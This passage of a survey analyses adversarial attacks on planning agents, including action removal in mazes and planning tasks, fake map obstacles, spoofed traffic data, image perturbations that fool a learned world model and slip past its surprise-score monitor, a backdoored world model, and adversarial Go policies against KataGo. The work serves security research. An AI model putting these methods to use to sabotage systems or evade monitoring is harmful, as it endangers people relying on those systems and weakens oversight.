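In the offline attack, the attacker runs its own search from the initial state towards the goal. Before exploring each new state, it takes the last few steps leading there, removes the constant facts and looks for an equivalent window in the table. If it finds one, it deletes the window's last action from the planning instance and continues searching without that action. It stops when it reaches the goal or runs out of removals.

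The attacker's planner can be much simpler than the agent's because the search doesn't have to finish. But the attacker never checks how much its removals will hinder the agent, and it uses its budget on the first matches it finds.

The cargo swap shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the table contains the window "load, fly, unload", and the attacker can remove two actions and uses breadth-first search, which examines short action sequences before longer ones. After three actions, the search finds two matches: plane 1 delivering cargo 1 to JFK, and plane 2 delivering cargo 2 to SFO. The attacker deletes both unloading actions. Each plane must now fly to the other airport, collect the cargo there and bring it back. That takes four flights instead of two, so the cost rises from 6 to 8.

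A better attacker would have made the problem unsolvable by deleting both actions that can unload cargo 1 at JFK. This attacker runs out of removals before the search reaches plane 2's unload action, because plane 2 has to fly to SFO before it can load cargo 1 and so needs four actions to deliver it.

### Blocking the agent's next step

The online attacker doesn't run a search of its own. Each time the agent moves, the attacker predicts its next state by choosing the neighbouring state that looks closest to the goal:

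$$S_{\text{next}} = \underset{S \,\in\, \text{successors}(S_{\text{current}})}{\arg\min} \; H(S)$$

Here $H$ is the attacker's heuristic. If the squares around the predicted position match a window, the attacker puts a wall there. The agent replans and moves, and the attacker repeats the process until it has no walls left or the agent arrives.

Vie and colleagues tested this on agents using D\* Lite, a path-finding algorithm that updates its route when the map changes. Their agent estimated distances in a straight line, while the black-box attacker counted horizontal and vertical steps. The two estimates can lead to different predictions. If the goal is four squares to the right and three up, a step to the right leaves a straight-line distance of about 4.2 and a step up leaves about 4.5. Counting steps gives 6 in both cases, so the black-box attacker can't tell which move the agent prefers.

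The prediction can also fail when both use the same heuristic. D\* Lite follows the shortest route on its current map, which may first lead away from the goal to get round a wall. The formula accounts only for the next step, so it would predict a move towards the wall.

### What each attacker knows

The five threat models combine these two settings with different amounts of information:

| Attacker | Timing | State known | Agent's heuristic | Agent's next state |
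|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | online | current | yes | yes |
| Heuristic only | online | current | yes | no |
| Black-box | online | current | no | no |
| Heuristic only | offline | initial | yes | – |
| Black-box | offline | initial | no | – |

All five attackers know the goal. Even the black-box attackers need to know which actions are possible and what typical problems look like, because they couldn't build a table without this knowledge. The published results cover only four of the five, because every offline experiment used the black-box version.

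### Results in mazes

To build the maze tables, Vie and colleagues generated 500 random mazes of 15 by 15 squares, in which about a quarter of the squares were walls. They counted an attack as successful if it made the agent's route longer or left no route at all.

| Online attacker | Success, 1 wall | Success, 2 walls | Added steps, 1 wall | Added steps, 2 walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 66.86% | 82.65% | 2.48 | 4.62 |
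| Heuristic only | 57.53% | 79.73% | 2.27 | 4.44 |
| Black-box | 60.41% | 82.75% | 2.53 | 5.48 |

The second wall helped every attacker considerably, but the effect of knowing more about the agent is less clear. The black-box attacker did better than the one that knew the agent's heuristic, and with two walls it matched the informed attacker. Vie and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs little knowledge, because an agent in a maze has so few possible moves that the next one is easy to guess.

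That may be right, but the black-box attacker also had a different table. Its table had 45 frequently occurring windows, while the other two attackers used 231 windows with no minimum frequency. A more selective table might have made up for worse predictions.

The paper also gives two sets of black-box results. The summary at the start of its evaluation reports success rates of 56.52% with one wall and 78.98% with two, instead of 60.41% and 82.75%. With the lower figures, attackers who know more succeed more often, and the black-box attacker comes last. The two sets differ by only about four percentage points, but whether knowing the agent's heuristic appears to help at all depends on which set is used.

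The table of 231 windows is puzzling too. Eight squares surround the centre of a window, and each is either open or a wall, so there are $2^8 = 256$ arrangements. Merging rotations leaves 70. If squares beyond the edge of the maze count as a third type, there are still only 110. Perhaps the table stored rotations separately. If so, it contained most of the possible arrangements, and the attacker would usually have found a match at the first square it examined. The attack would then have done little more than put a wall in front of the agent.

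The attack adds few steps, and in a maze without diagonal moves the number added is always even. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, each step changes the colour, so all routes between the same two squares have odd lengths or all have even lengths. The paper doesn't state whether its averages cover only the routes that got longer or every maze, including those where the attack failed. In the first case, one wall typically added two steps, the smallest possible detour. In the second, the informed attacker's successful single walls added at least 3.7 steps on average.

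### Results on planning tasks

For the offline tests, the agent used Fast Downward, a general planner that searches forward from the initial state. Vie and colleagues ran it on each task, used the window method to remove up to ten actions, and ran the planner again with the same settings. The tasks, most of which came from planning competitions, included directing ground traffic at Munich airport and distributing data processing across a network of servers.

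The table gives success rates with up to four removals. The other columns show how much the average plan cost rose with one, four and ten removals, in each domain's own units.

| Domain | Success rate | 1 removal | 4 removals | 10 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 100% | 4.72 | unsolvable | unsolvable |
| Openstacks | 100% | unsolvable | unsolvable | unsolvable |
| Floortile | 95.00% | 2.60 | 5.05 | 3.35 |
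| Barman | 85.71% | 0.21 | 8.57 | 14.50 |
| Hiking | 75.00% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Tetris | 70.59% | 9.18 | 16.47 | 23.29 |
| Data-network | 41.67% | 56.75 | 73.83 | 120.16 |

Removing one action made every Openstacks task unsolvable, and removing two made every Airport task unsolvable. In some other competition domains, removing three of more than 500 actions made 70% of the tasks unsolvable. These results are more impressive than the maze detours, especially because the attacker knew nothing about Fast Downward and used a much weaker planner.

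The percentages in the lower five rows are consistent with very small test sets: 19 of 20 tasks in Floortile, 12 of 14 in Barman, 15 of 20 in Hiking, 12 of 17 in Tetris and 5 of 12 in Data-network. With so few tasks, the differences between Barman, Hiking and Tetris could easily be due to chance.

The text gives the success rate for Data-network as 58.32%, not 41.67%. These figures correspond to about 7 and 5 tasks out of 12, so one of them may be the share of attacks that failed. With either figure, Data-network was the hardest domain to attack.

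### Averages that hide the worst attacks

In Hiking, the average damage fell from 2.20 to 1.05 as the attacker removed more actions, probably because more tasks became unsolvable. Vie and colleagues left unsolvable tasks out of their averages, so an attack that stops the agent completely can lower the reported damage.

The calculation may be even more misleading than that, because the unsolvable tasks probably stayed in the average with an added cost of zero, as if the attack had done nothing. If the average had covered only the tasks that could still be solved, the divisor would have shrunk as tasks dropped out. But in Tetris, every average from one to ten removals is a whole number divided by 17. The other four domains in the lower part of the table show the same pattern, with divisors that match the test sets above.

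Some removals also lowered the cost of plans. With six removals, the average plan cost in Data-network fell by 7 units. Removing actions can't improve the best possible plan, but Fast Downward, as configured here, isn't guaranteed to find one. Its heuristic often gave many Data-network states the same score, and the planner broke these ties at random, so a removal could push the search towards a better plan that it had missed.

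The planner may also find a worse plan the second time by chance, and the attack then counts as a success even if the removed action didn't matter. Running the planner several times on the unaltered task would show how much its plan costs vary without an attack.

Speicher and colleagues had measured a related effect four years earlier. In their leader–follower tasks, they replaced the follower's optimal planner with a faster one that doesn't guarantee optimal plans, and compared the curves of damage against sabotage effort. Some of the apparent damage came from the faster planner itself, since the area under its curve was about 10% larger on average, and twice as large in one domain where it often took very indirect routes.

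### Do independent subgoals protect a plan?

Vie and colleagues attribute the low success rate in Data-network to its independent subgoals. An agent delivering two packages can plan each delivery separately and join the plans in either order. If the attacker disrupts one delivery, the agent only has to replan that delivery. Floortile and Hiking tasks can't be divided this way, so a removal disrupts the whole plan.

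Independence between subgoals makes replanning easier, but it doesn't stop the total cost from rising. If two deliveries are fully independent, their costs add up, so raising the cost of one raises the total by the same amount. Independence doesn't prevent failure either, because the agent has to achieve every subgoal. That is why Pozanco and colleagues could make every task unsolvable by blocking a single part of the goal.

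The cargo swap showed that the window method doesn't concentrate its removals, so independent subgoals may still protect an agent from that method in particular. If a planner has many separate subgoals and several ways to achieve each one, an attacker using the method has many chances to waste its budget.

### The missing baseline

Vie and colleagues don't report what happens if the attacker removes actions at random. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the damage comes from the windows rather than the fragility of the tasks. Openstacks tasks that become unsolvable after one removal might also become unsolvable after many other single removals.

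Tang and colleagues did include random placement in their later study of robot arms. In one scene, their heatmap attack cut a planner's success rate to 80.6% with a single box, but a randomly placed box cut it to 81.0%, so the choice of position made almost no difference. With three boxes, the heatmap attack reduced the rate to 38.6%, while random placement reduced it only to 79.4%.

In the mazes, putting a wall on a random open square would be too weak a baseline, because the wall would usually miss the agent's route. A better baseline would put the wall on the agent's predicted next square at a random moment. This attacker would have the same information as the window attacker but no table, so any difference between them would come from the windows.

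An upper limit to compare with the 66.86% would also help. Some mazes have several equally short routes, so no single wall can lengthen the journey if the agent sees it before setting out. Vie and colleagues used brute force to find the best wall in each of the 500 practice mazes. The share of test mazes in which brute force finds any damaging wall could serve as the limit, although a wall that appears during the journey can do damage in mazes where a wall seen beforehand can't.

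Defenders have no simple indicator of how close a task is to failing. Pozanco and colleagues guided their search towards changes that made plans longer and planning slower, on the theory that such tasks were closer to becoming unsolvable. This worked no better than their unguided searches. Windows from small problems might be a better guide, but testing that would require running both methods on the same tasks.

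### Why the two sets of results don't compare timing

The highest success rate was 100% offline and about 83% online, but these rates don't show which timing is more dangerous, because the tests used different planners and domains. The online attacker faced D\* Lite in mazes with one or two walls, while the offline attacker faced Fast Downward in other domains with up to four removals.

The units of the budget also differ. A grounded action in a maze is a move from one square to another. A wall makes a square unreachable, so it removes the moves into that square from up to four neighbours. Under the paper's definition of an adversarial change, an attacker could therefore remove up to four actions with one wall and up to eight with two.

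The agents also learned of changes at different times. Fast Downward received the altered task before it planned, as with the open removal on the S–A–T map. The D\* Lite agent learned of each wall when it appeared, usually in front of the agent. The offline results therefore include no hidden blockages, which can do as much damage as a live attacker.

### How to compare timing fairly

A fair comparison would use the same tasks, agent and budget throughout, with an optimal planner so that random variation in plan quality doesn't look like damage. It would also separate the time at which the attacker chooses a removal from the time at which the agent discovers it. One way to do this is to record a live attack and then replay its removals under other conditions:

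| Condition | How the attacker chooses | When the agent finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Live attack | reacts to the agent's moves | during the journey |
| Hidden replay | copies the live attack's removals | during the journey |
| Open replay | copies the live attack's removals | before planning |
| Best open attack | searches for the most damaging removals | before planning |

The difference between the live attack and the hidden replay measures what the attacker gains from reacting. For a predictable agent, this difference should be zero unless the live attacker closed roads the agent had already crossed. An agent that makes random choices may take another route in the replay and never reach some of the blockages.

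The difference between the hidden and open replays measures how much late discovery harms the agent. On the S–A–T map, late discovery accounts for all the extra damage done by the live attack.

The comparison must include the best open attack because a removal that works well as a surprise may work poorly when the agent can see it. An offline attacker who knows that the agent will see everything would choose a different removal. Random removals, both hidden and open, would complete the comparison.

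Costs should include the distance the agent travelled before it met a blockage, and the results should give the share of unsolvable or stranded runs separately. Medians would work better than averages, since a median stays finite as long as fewer than half the runs have infinite cost. The experimenters would also have to decide how long each attacker may compute. Giving both the same time isolates the effect of timing, but extra time is one of an offline attacker's advantages, so it makes sense to test both with equal time and with more time for the offline attacker.

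### Later evidence on timing

Nobody appears to have run this whole experiment on a classical planner, but later studies supply parts of it. Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, attacked robots that used A\*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. Their malicious program copied the robot's initial route, tried an obstacle at each step along it, and chose the position that lengthened the route most. It used only the initial plan, as an offline attacker would, but introduced the obstacle during the journey because the robot started moving while the program was still calculating.

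In a simulated warehouse, the robot travelled from the centre to each of 23 destinations three times with an attack and three times without. The obstacles delayed it by an average of 17.8 seconds, or 36%. In 8.7% of attacks, the obstacle came too late or was in a poor position, so the robot got past with little disruption. Szvoren and colleagues report that obstacles introduced early tended to cause smaller delays, because the robot could change its route with less backtracking. This fits the S–A–T map, where the penalty grows with the distance the agent has travelled before it learns of the closure. But the researchers didn't choose when the obstacles appeared. The program needed longer for longer routes, so late obstacles may also have differed in other ways.

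In tests on a real four-legged robot, the average delay varied with the surroundings, from 86% in a tunnel to 10% in a T-shaped layout and 2% at a simple turn. The success rate was 100% in all three, so it did not distinguish severe delays from trivial ones.

*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison for a planner that works from camera images. It altered either the goal image or the live camera frames in the same 300 episodes and found that both did similar damage. Timing can also determine whether a precaution works. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), an agent hid its destination from an observer who could place one obstacle in its way. The deceptive route outperformed the alternatives when the observer acted during a critical part of the journey.

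### How an attacker could make such changes

In the experiments, removing an action meant deleting it from a list. Vie and colleagues describe several ways an attacker might achieve something similar in practice, from false messages between cars to shadows and reflections that confuse a robot's vision. Most of these would be much less precise than deleting a single action. A grounded action such as "unload cargo 5 from plane 2 at Phoenix" involves one cargo and one plane, but disabling the loading equipment at Phoenix would stop every plane from unloading there. That could do more damage than the experiments suggest, but it would also be easier to notice.

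Simon Weckert's 99 phones are the paper's most concrete example. According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), each phone in his cart had its own SIM card and was running navigation in Google Maps. The trick worked only while someone was pulling the cart, because the jam didn't appear if it stopped. It also needed an empty street, because the map showed normal traffic again if a single vehicle drove past at normal speed.

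The evidence that the hack worked is reasonable but incomplete. Android Authority initially warned that the video could be a ruse because Weckert had given few details. A Google Maps engineer said he believed it was possible, and Google's official response was friendly and didn't dispute it. Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks*, the page for an award the work received, describes cars being sent along other routes. Neither source gives the number of drivers who changed route, so the case is better evidence of a false traffic display than of an effect on anyone's journey.

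Researchers have carried out similar attacks without a cart. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) showed that one attacker could pose as many users of a navigation service with few resources. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015), the researchers worked out how the Waze app communicated with its servers and wrote a program that imitated the app. They estimated that an ordinary server could run tens of thousands of these imaginary vehicles. In their test, false congestion appeared on Waze after five minutes and stayed until the test ended. The congestion didn't spread to Google Maps, but Google Maps showed false accidents and roadworks from Waze without checking them.

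A five-minute wait matters little to an attacker who wants to influence tomorrow morning's routes, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 4 kilometres in that time. An attacker using false congestion against a moving car would therefore have to predict the driver's position several junctions ahead, whereas the online attacker in the maze could place a wall before the agent's next step.

The attack by Szvoren and colleagues most closely matches the simulated removals. Their program wrote a false obstacle into the robot's map at an exact position, without changing anything in the room. An attacker needs malicious software on the robot or control of its communications to do this. Someone with that access might be able to stop the robot altogether, but Szvoren and colleagues point out that a delay is less likely to attract attention.

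## Attacks on planners that use learned models

Szvoren and colleagues could put a false obstacle at an exact position because their robot planned on an explicit map. Many newer planners replace this map with neural networks trained on recorded experience to predict how a scene will change when the agent acts. An attacker can mislead such a planner by changing how its network interprets a picture, without moving anything in the world.

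### Planning towards a goal image

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small planner of this kind with two networks. The encoder turns a camera image into a list of 192 numbers, called an embedding. The predictor estimates the embedding of the next image from an embedding and an action. Both networks learn from recordings of images and actions, with no description of any task.

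The user sets a task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The planner then goes through these steps:

1. It encodes the current camera image and the goal image.
2. It samples 300 action sequences and predicts the embedding that each would lead to.
3. It keeps the 30 sequences that end nearest the goal's embedding, samples 300 more that resemble them, and repeats this for 30 rounds.
4. It carries out the first part of the resulting sequence, takes a new camera image and starts again.

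The planner measures nearness with the cost

$$C(a_{1:H}) = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{z}_H$ is the predicted embedding after the actions $a_1, \dots, a_H$ and $z_g$ is the embedding of the goal image. Everything the planner knows about the scene and the goal comes through the encoder, so an attacker who can fool the encoder doesn't have to touch anything else.

The main test below uses Push-T, a task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block towards a target position. The block has to end up within about 9 pixels and 20 degrees of the target.

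### Making the block appear to be elsewhere

In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues attack LeWorldModel through its images alone. The attacker first renders a fake scene, identical to the real one except that the block is about 17 pixels from its true position, or twice the error that the task allows. The attacker then looks for a tiny change to the real image that gives it almost the same embedding as the fake scene:

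$$o' = \underset{\lVert o' - o \rVert_\infty \le 4/255}{\arg\min} \; \lVert E(o') - E(\tilde{o}) \rVert^2$$

Here $o$ is the real image, $\tilde{o}$ is the fake scene, $E$ is the encoder and $o'$ is the altered image. The limit of 4/255 means that each colour value in a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 4. The altered image looks the same as the original to a human. The attacker finds it by repeatedly adjusting all the pixels in the direction that brings the two embeddings closer together, which takes about half a second on one graphics processor.

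The attacker needs the encoder's weights, which are public, and a way to render the fake scene. They don't need access to the predictor or the planner.

The block is a good target to fake because its position dominates the planner's cost. Moving the block one pixel changes the embedding about three times as much as moving the disc one pixel. Copying only the block's position and angle from one scene into another reproduced 99% of the squared distance between the two scenes' embeddings.

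Bhosikar and colleagues tested whether the attack changed the block's encoded position or only scrambled the embedding. They trained a separate network to read positions from embeddings of clean images. After the attack, this network placed the block nearer to its false position than its true one in 73% of scenes, compared with fewer than 1% for random noise twice as strong. The network's estimate of the disc's position moved by about 6 pixels under the attack.

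### The same deception before and during the episode

In the offline attack, the researchers applied this perturbation only to the goal image, once before the episode. In the online attack, they applied it only to the camera frame, each time the planner replanned. The table gives the planner's success rate over 300 Push-T episodes.

| Change to the images | Goal image | Camera frames |
|---|---|---|
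| None | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Random noise, up to 8/255 | 87.7% | 88.3% |
| Attack, up to 4/255 | 32.3% | 35.3% |
| Attack, up to 8/255 | 21.3% | 25.3% |
| Fake scene itself | 18.3% | 27.0% |

In the last row, the fake scene replaces the real image, so the row shows the effect of a perfect deception. With a limit of 4/255, the goal-image attack achieved about 80% of that effect and the camera attack about 86%. The noise results rule out the possibility that the planner fails simply because the images are slightly damaged.

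The difference between 32.3% and 35.3% is nine episodes and could easily be due to chance. The two attacks probably did similar damage because they create the same error in opposite directions. The planner pushes the block 17 pixels too far if the goal image shows the target 17 pixels too far to the right, and stops 17 pixels short if the camera shows the block 17 pixels too far to the right.

Replanning doesn't correct either error. A replanning agent on the S–A–T map eventually reaches the closed road and learns the truth, but this planner only compares one embedding with another. Every new plan still aims at the false goal or, if the camera frames are false, starts from another false position.

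The camera attack needs a new perturbation for every frame, but it repeats the same deception. The attacker doesn't wait for a critical push or choose a new false position in response to the agent's moves. The experiment therefore compares two places to insert false information, but doesn't measure how much an attacker could gain by choosing that information strategically.

The offline attack did better on a second task, Two-Room, where an agent must move between two rooms. With a limit of 8/255, altering the goal image cut the success rate from 86.0% to 30.0%, while altering the camera frames cut it to 48.0%. Acting during the episode therefore gave this attacker no advantage on either task and required more computation.

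An attack that changes the encoder's output as intended doesn't always make the plan fail. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the goal-image attack at 8/255 reduced the squared distance to the fake embedding by 97%, but the success rate fell only from 70.0% to 53.2%. In 73% of the episodes, the cube started close enough to its goal to count as a success, and in the rest the unattacked planner succeeded only 39% of the time. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must reach a given pose, the success rate fell from 61.2% to 26.0%.

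In Reacher, the researchers' renderer drew the chequered floor slightly out of line with the training images. Goal images from this renderer cut the planner's success from 56% to 27% without any attack, even though they showed the arm in the correct pose. The researchers avoided the problem by using real frames from the dataset as their fake scenes.

### What the surprise score can detect

LeWorldModel has a built-in measure that could serve as an alarm. After each action, the surprise score compares the embedding that the model predicted with the embedding of the new camera image:

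$$\text{surprise}_{t+1} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Maes and colleagues introduced the score to test whether the model had learned some physics. The score rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour.

Bhosikar and colleagues tested the score on 498 Push-T clips, with the alarm set to go off on 5% of clean clips. These are the results for the 4/255 attack:

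| Altered input | Rise in surprise | Clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One camera frame | 70 times | 100% |
| Every camera frame | 5.4 times | 57% |
| Goal image | no effect | none |

A single false frame looks like a sudden jump. If the block has been at position 100 and one frame shows it at 117, the error is large because the model predicted a position close to 100. When every frame is false, the errors mostly cancel out. The model receives 117, predicts that a push will move the block to 119, and then receives a false frame that shows it at 119. The remaining error may come from imperfect perturbations, or from contact between the objects, since the disc now appears to move the block without touching it.

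The monitor's score can't detect a goal image that the attacker altered before the episode. The model predicts only what the camera will show next, and this attack doesn't tamper with the camera images.

The 57% figure probably overstates how well the monitor works, because the attacker in this test did not try to keep surprise low. A defence-aware attacker could add that aim to the objective. Checking the model's weights doesn't help either, because the attacker hasn't changed them. LeWorldModel's training includes a term that keeps the embeddings spread out in a bell-shaped distribution, and the researchers tried using the same statistic as an alarm, but it flagged between 49% and 100% of clean clips with little movement.

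### Attacks on agents with memory

Dreamer, another family of agents, uses a learned model mainly during training, when the agent tries out actions in futures that the model predicts. After training, the agent picks each action directly, without searching, but it keeps a running memory of its observations. An attacker who corrupts that memory early may affect decisions long after the input images are clean again.

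Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ARB4WM* on four such agents and 20 simulated control tasks. They altered every frame, only those in the first or second half of the episode, or one in every few. Early or frequent changes did the most harm. Memory is one likely reason, but an early mistake also puts the agent in a worse position and leaves more time to lose points. Compressing, smoothing or adding noise to the images recovered little performance once the attacker took these defences into account.

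The attacker in that study had several possible aims, such as changing the agent's action, lowering its estimate of how well it was doing, or shifting its memory. Attacks on the agent's estimates and memory could be as damaging as attacks on its actions. Tests may understate the danger if the aim, timing and strength of the attacks are chosen by hand. *WMAttack* (2026) describes an automated search over these choices that found stronger attacks than the hand-picked ones.

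An attacker can also act before the user has the model. In *When the World Lies* (2026), the attacker publishes a version of a learned world model that contains a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger in the image. The backdoor survives further training by the user and does nothing until the agent encounters the trigger.

### Planners that fool themselves

Even without an attacker, a planner's own search can lead it to choose worse plans. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a related planner called DINO-WM on a task in which an agent must get through a door in a wall. They stopped the search after each round and carried out the best plan so far. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the planner's estimate of the cost kept improving.

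The search picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which may be low because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it. A longer search finds more plans of the second kind. On this task, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. For LeWorldModel, the figure was 47% on Reacher but 8% on Push-T, so this effect can't explain the collapse under attack on Push-T.

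The model's predictions barely distinguish these bad plans from good ones, because the search selected both for looking successful. Tian and colleagues instead added a small network that infers the movement connecting two consecutive predicted states. The planner penalizes a plan if this movement doesn't match its actions. The model predicts one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same place, so the check compares only the sum of the five actions. Adding this check raised success on the door task from 39% to 76%.

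This check probably wouldn't stop the goal-image attack, because a good plan for reaching a false goal is still consistent with the model's predictions.

### Driving planners and accurate-looking perception

In many self-driving systems, one module detects the surrounding cars and pedestrians, and a separate planner decides how to drive. Engineers often score the first module on its own, by how closely its output matches the real scene. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) showed that a high score doesn't guarantee a safe plan, by constructing planner inputs with errors that made the planner fail even though the inputs scored very well on several perception measures.

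They found these errors with a boundary attack, which starts from an input that already causes a failure and moves it step by step towards the correct input, keeping only the steps after which the failure still happens. The final input is nearly correct but still causes the failure. The method works on a black box because the attacker only has to run the planner and see what it does. It succeeded against two planners in several city and motorway scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator.

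Errors close to the harmful ones usually did no harm, so random mistakes by a perception module would rarely cause harm, just as random noise didn't hurt LeWorldModel. This would also make an attack harder on the road. Sadeghi and colleagues fed the errors straight into the planner, but a real attacker would have to make the perception module produce almost exactly the right error.

The survey by Li and colleagues lists an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it, which would give an attacker the access that the LeWorldModel camera attack assumes. Another attack in the survey alters only a few frames to make a system lose track of an object for much longer than those frames last.

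### Altered positions in Go

Go programs also combine neural networks with planning, but they don't have to learn what their actions do, because the rules determine exactly which position follows each move. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and compete for territory. A program such as KataGo has a network trained to pick out promising moves and estimate the chance of winning from a position. A tree search uses those moves to decide which continuations to explore and the estimates to evaluate them. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

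In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues attacked this judgement by altering the position before the program chose a move. They took positions from recorded games and added one stone, or one of each colour, where it should make no difference. They used a strong version of KataGo with 800 visits as the referee. An added stone counted as meaningless if it changed the referee's estimate of the winning chance by no more than 10 percentage points. The attack succeeded if the program then chose a move that lowered its winning chance by at least 50 points.

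Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average, and checking them all with the referee would have taken too long. Lan and colleagues first ran the much faster target network on each position and used the referee only if the network's output changed enough. This filter removed more than 99% of the candidates.

Attacks that added two stones succeeded against KataGo's network without search in 92% of games. KataGo with search was tested on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. With 50 visits, the attack succeeded in 68% of them using two stones and 21% using one. (The paper's abstract gives 58%, which is the figure in its results for attacks on the estimated chance of winning.) A very small amount of search made KataGo more vulnerable. One stone was enough in 84% of games without search, but in all of them with five visits.

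These percentages are the share of games in which the attacker found at least one altered position that KataGo misplayed, so they don't mean that KataGo misplays most altered positions. The mistakes were often elementary. Three amateur players recognised all the sampled mistakes made by the network alone as losing moves, and 70% of those made by the program with search.

The attacks worked partly because the network gave too much weight to the most recent move. Lan and colleagues averaged the network's suggestions over two versions of the game's history with different last moves. When the network played without search, this cut the attacks' success rate from 84% to 58% with one stone, and from 100% to 89% with two.

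This is an offline attack on the initial state, and the program sees the whole altered board before it moves. A classical planner would plan correctly for the new board, but KataGo can fail because it misjudges it. However, nobody can add extra stones in a real match. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) object in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that an attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves could just make the opponent resign.

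### Opponents that respond to every move

Wang and colleagues' attacker could only play an ordinary game, placing one stone at a time. They trained it by having it play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. During its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could run the network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

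Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. The adversary was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Lan and colleagues consider this a weak result because the adversary would lose under the scoring people normally use. With a simple rule that stopped it from passing early, KataGo beat the adversary in all 1,000 test games.

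Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. The table shows how often it beat the unpatched KataGo.

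| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps, but slowly. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on powerful home computers.

This attack takes place during play, but most of the computation happens beforehand. Training the adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of what KataGo's training took. During a game the adversary used only 600 visits per move, and using more didn't help. It learned a general strategy rather than a fixed sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team studied its games, copied the strategy without computer help, and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela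 Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

Search protected KataGo far better against added stones than against this trained opponent, but the comparison isn't a fair measure of how timing matters, because almost everything else about the attacks differed too. Lan and colleagues allowed at most two added stones, which had to be irrelevant to the result, while the trained opponent chose half the moves in a whole game and had practised against its target. The LeWorldModel study held the perturbation constant, but it lacked the strategic attacker that the Go studies have.

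### Defences for Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This soon made KataGo almost immune to the existing adversary. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and the retrained adversary won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

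In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because they suspected that the convolutional design might have trouble recognising large rings. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. They then trained a new attacker against each finished defence.

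| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Defender's visits |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race, final attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race, separate attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All these search settings are high. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 KataGo plays better than any human with just 64 visits, and that their transformer matches top humans with 32,768 visits.

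The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defender had 4,096 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that a ring attack on the December 2023 KataGo won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. But the new attackers took much less computation to train than the programs they beat. The one in the first row used 6% of its target's training computation, and the one in the fourth row used less than 5%.

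Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo's developer says in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that these include the attack on the transformer and the separate attack on the arms-race defender. The exception is the first row, where the attacker set up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't legally recapture. Human players handle the different rings about equally easily, but a program trained against one shape often failed against another.

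These tests show the difference between two meanings of "adaptive". The original ring adversary was adaptive in the theorists' sense because it responded to every move, but it had not been trained against the new defences and almost always lost to them. Retraining made it adaptive in the other sense, defence-aware, and it started winning again.

That preparation relies on a target that stays the same, and every attacker here practised against a frozen copy of the program it would later face. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the defender keep learning while attackers probe it, but they didn't test this. Their arms race used 18 times as much computation to find attacks as to defend against them, so faster ways to find attacks would let a defender train against many more.

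Nobody appears to have published a new test of this kind on KataGo since 2024. *ResTNet* (2024) proposed a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers as a defence against the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this type as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable. KataGo has since added support for transformers, mainly because they play better for the same amount of computation. The 78% in the table gives little reason to expect that change alone to remove the weakness.

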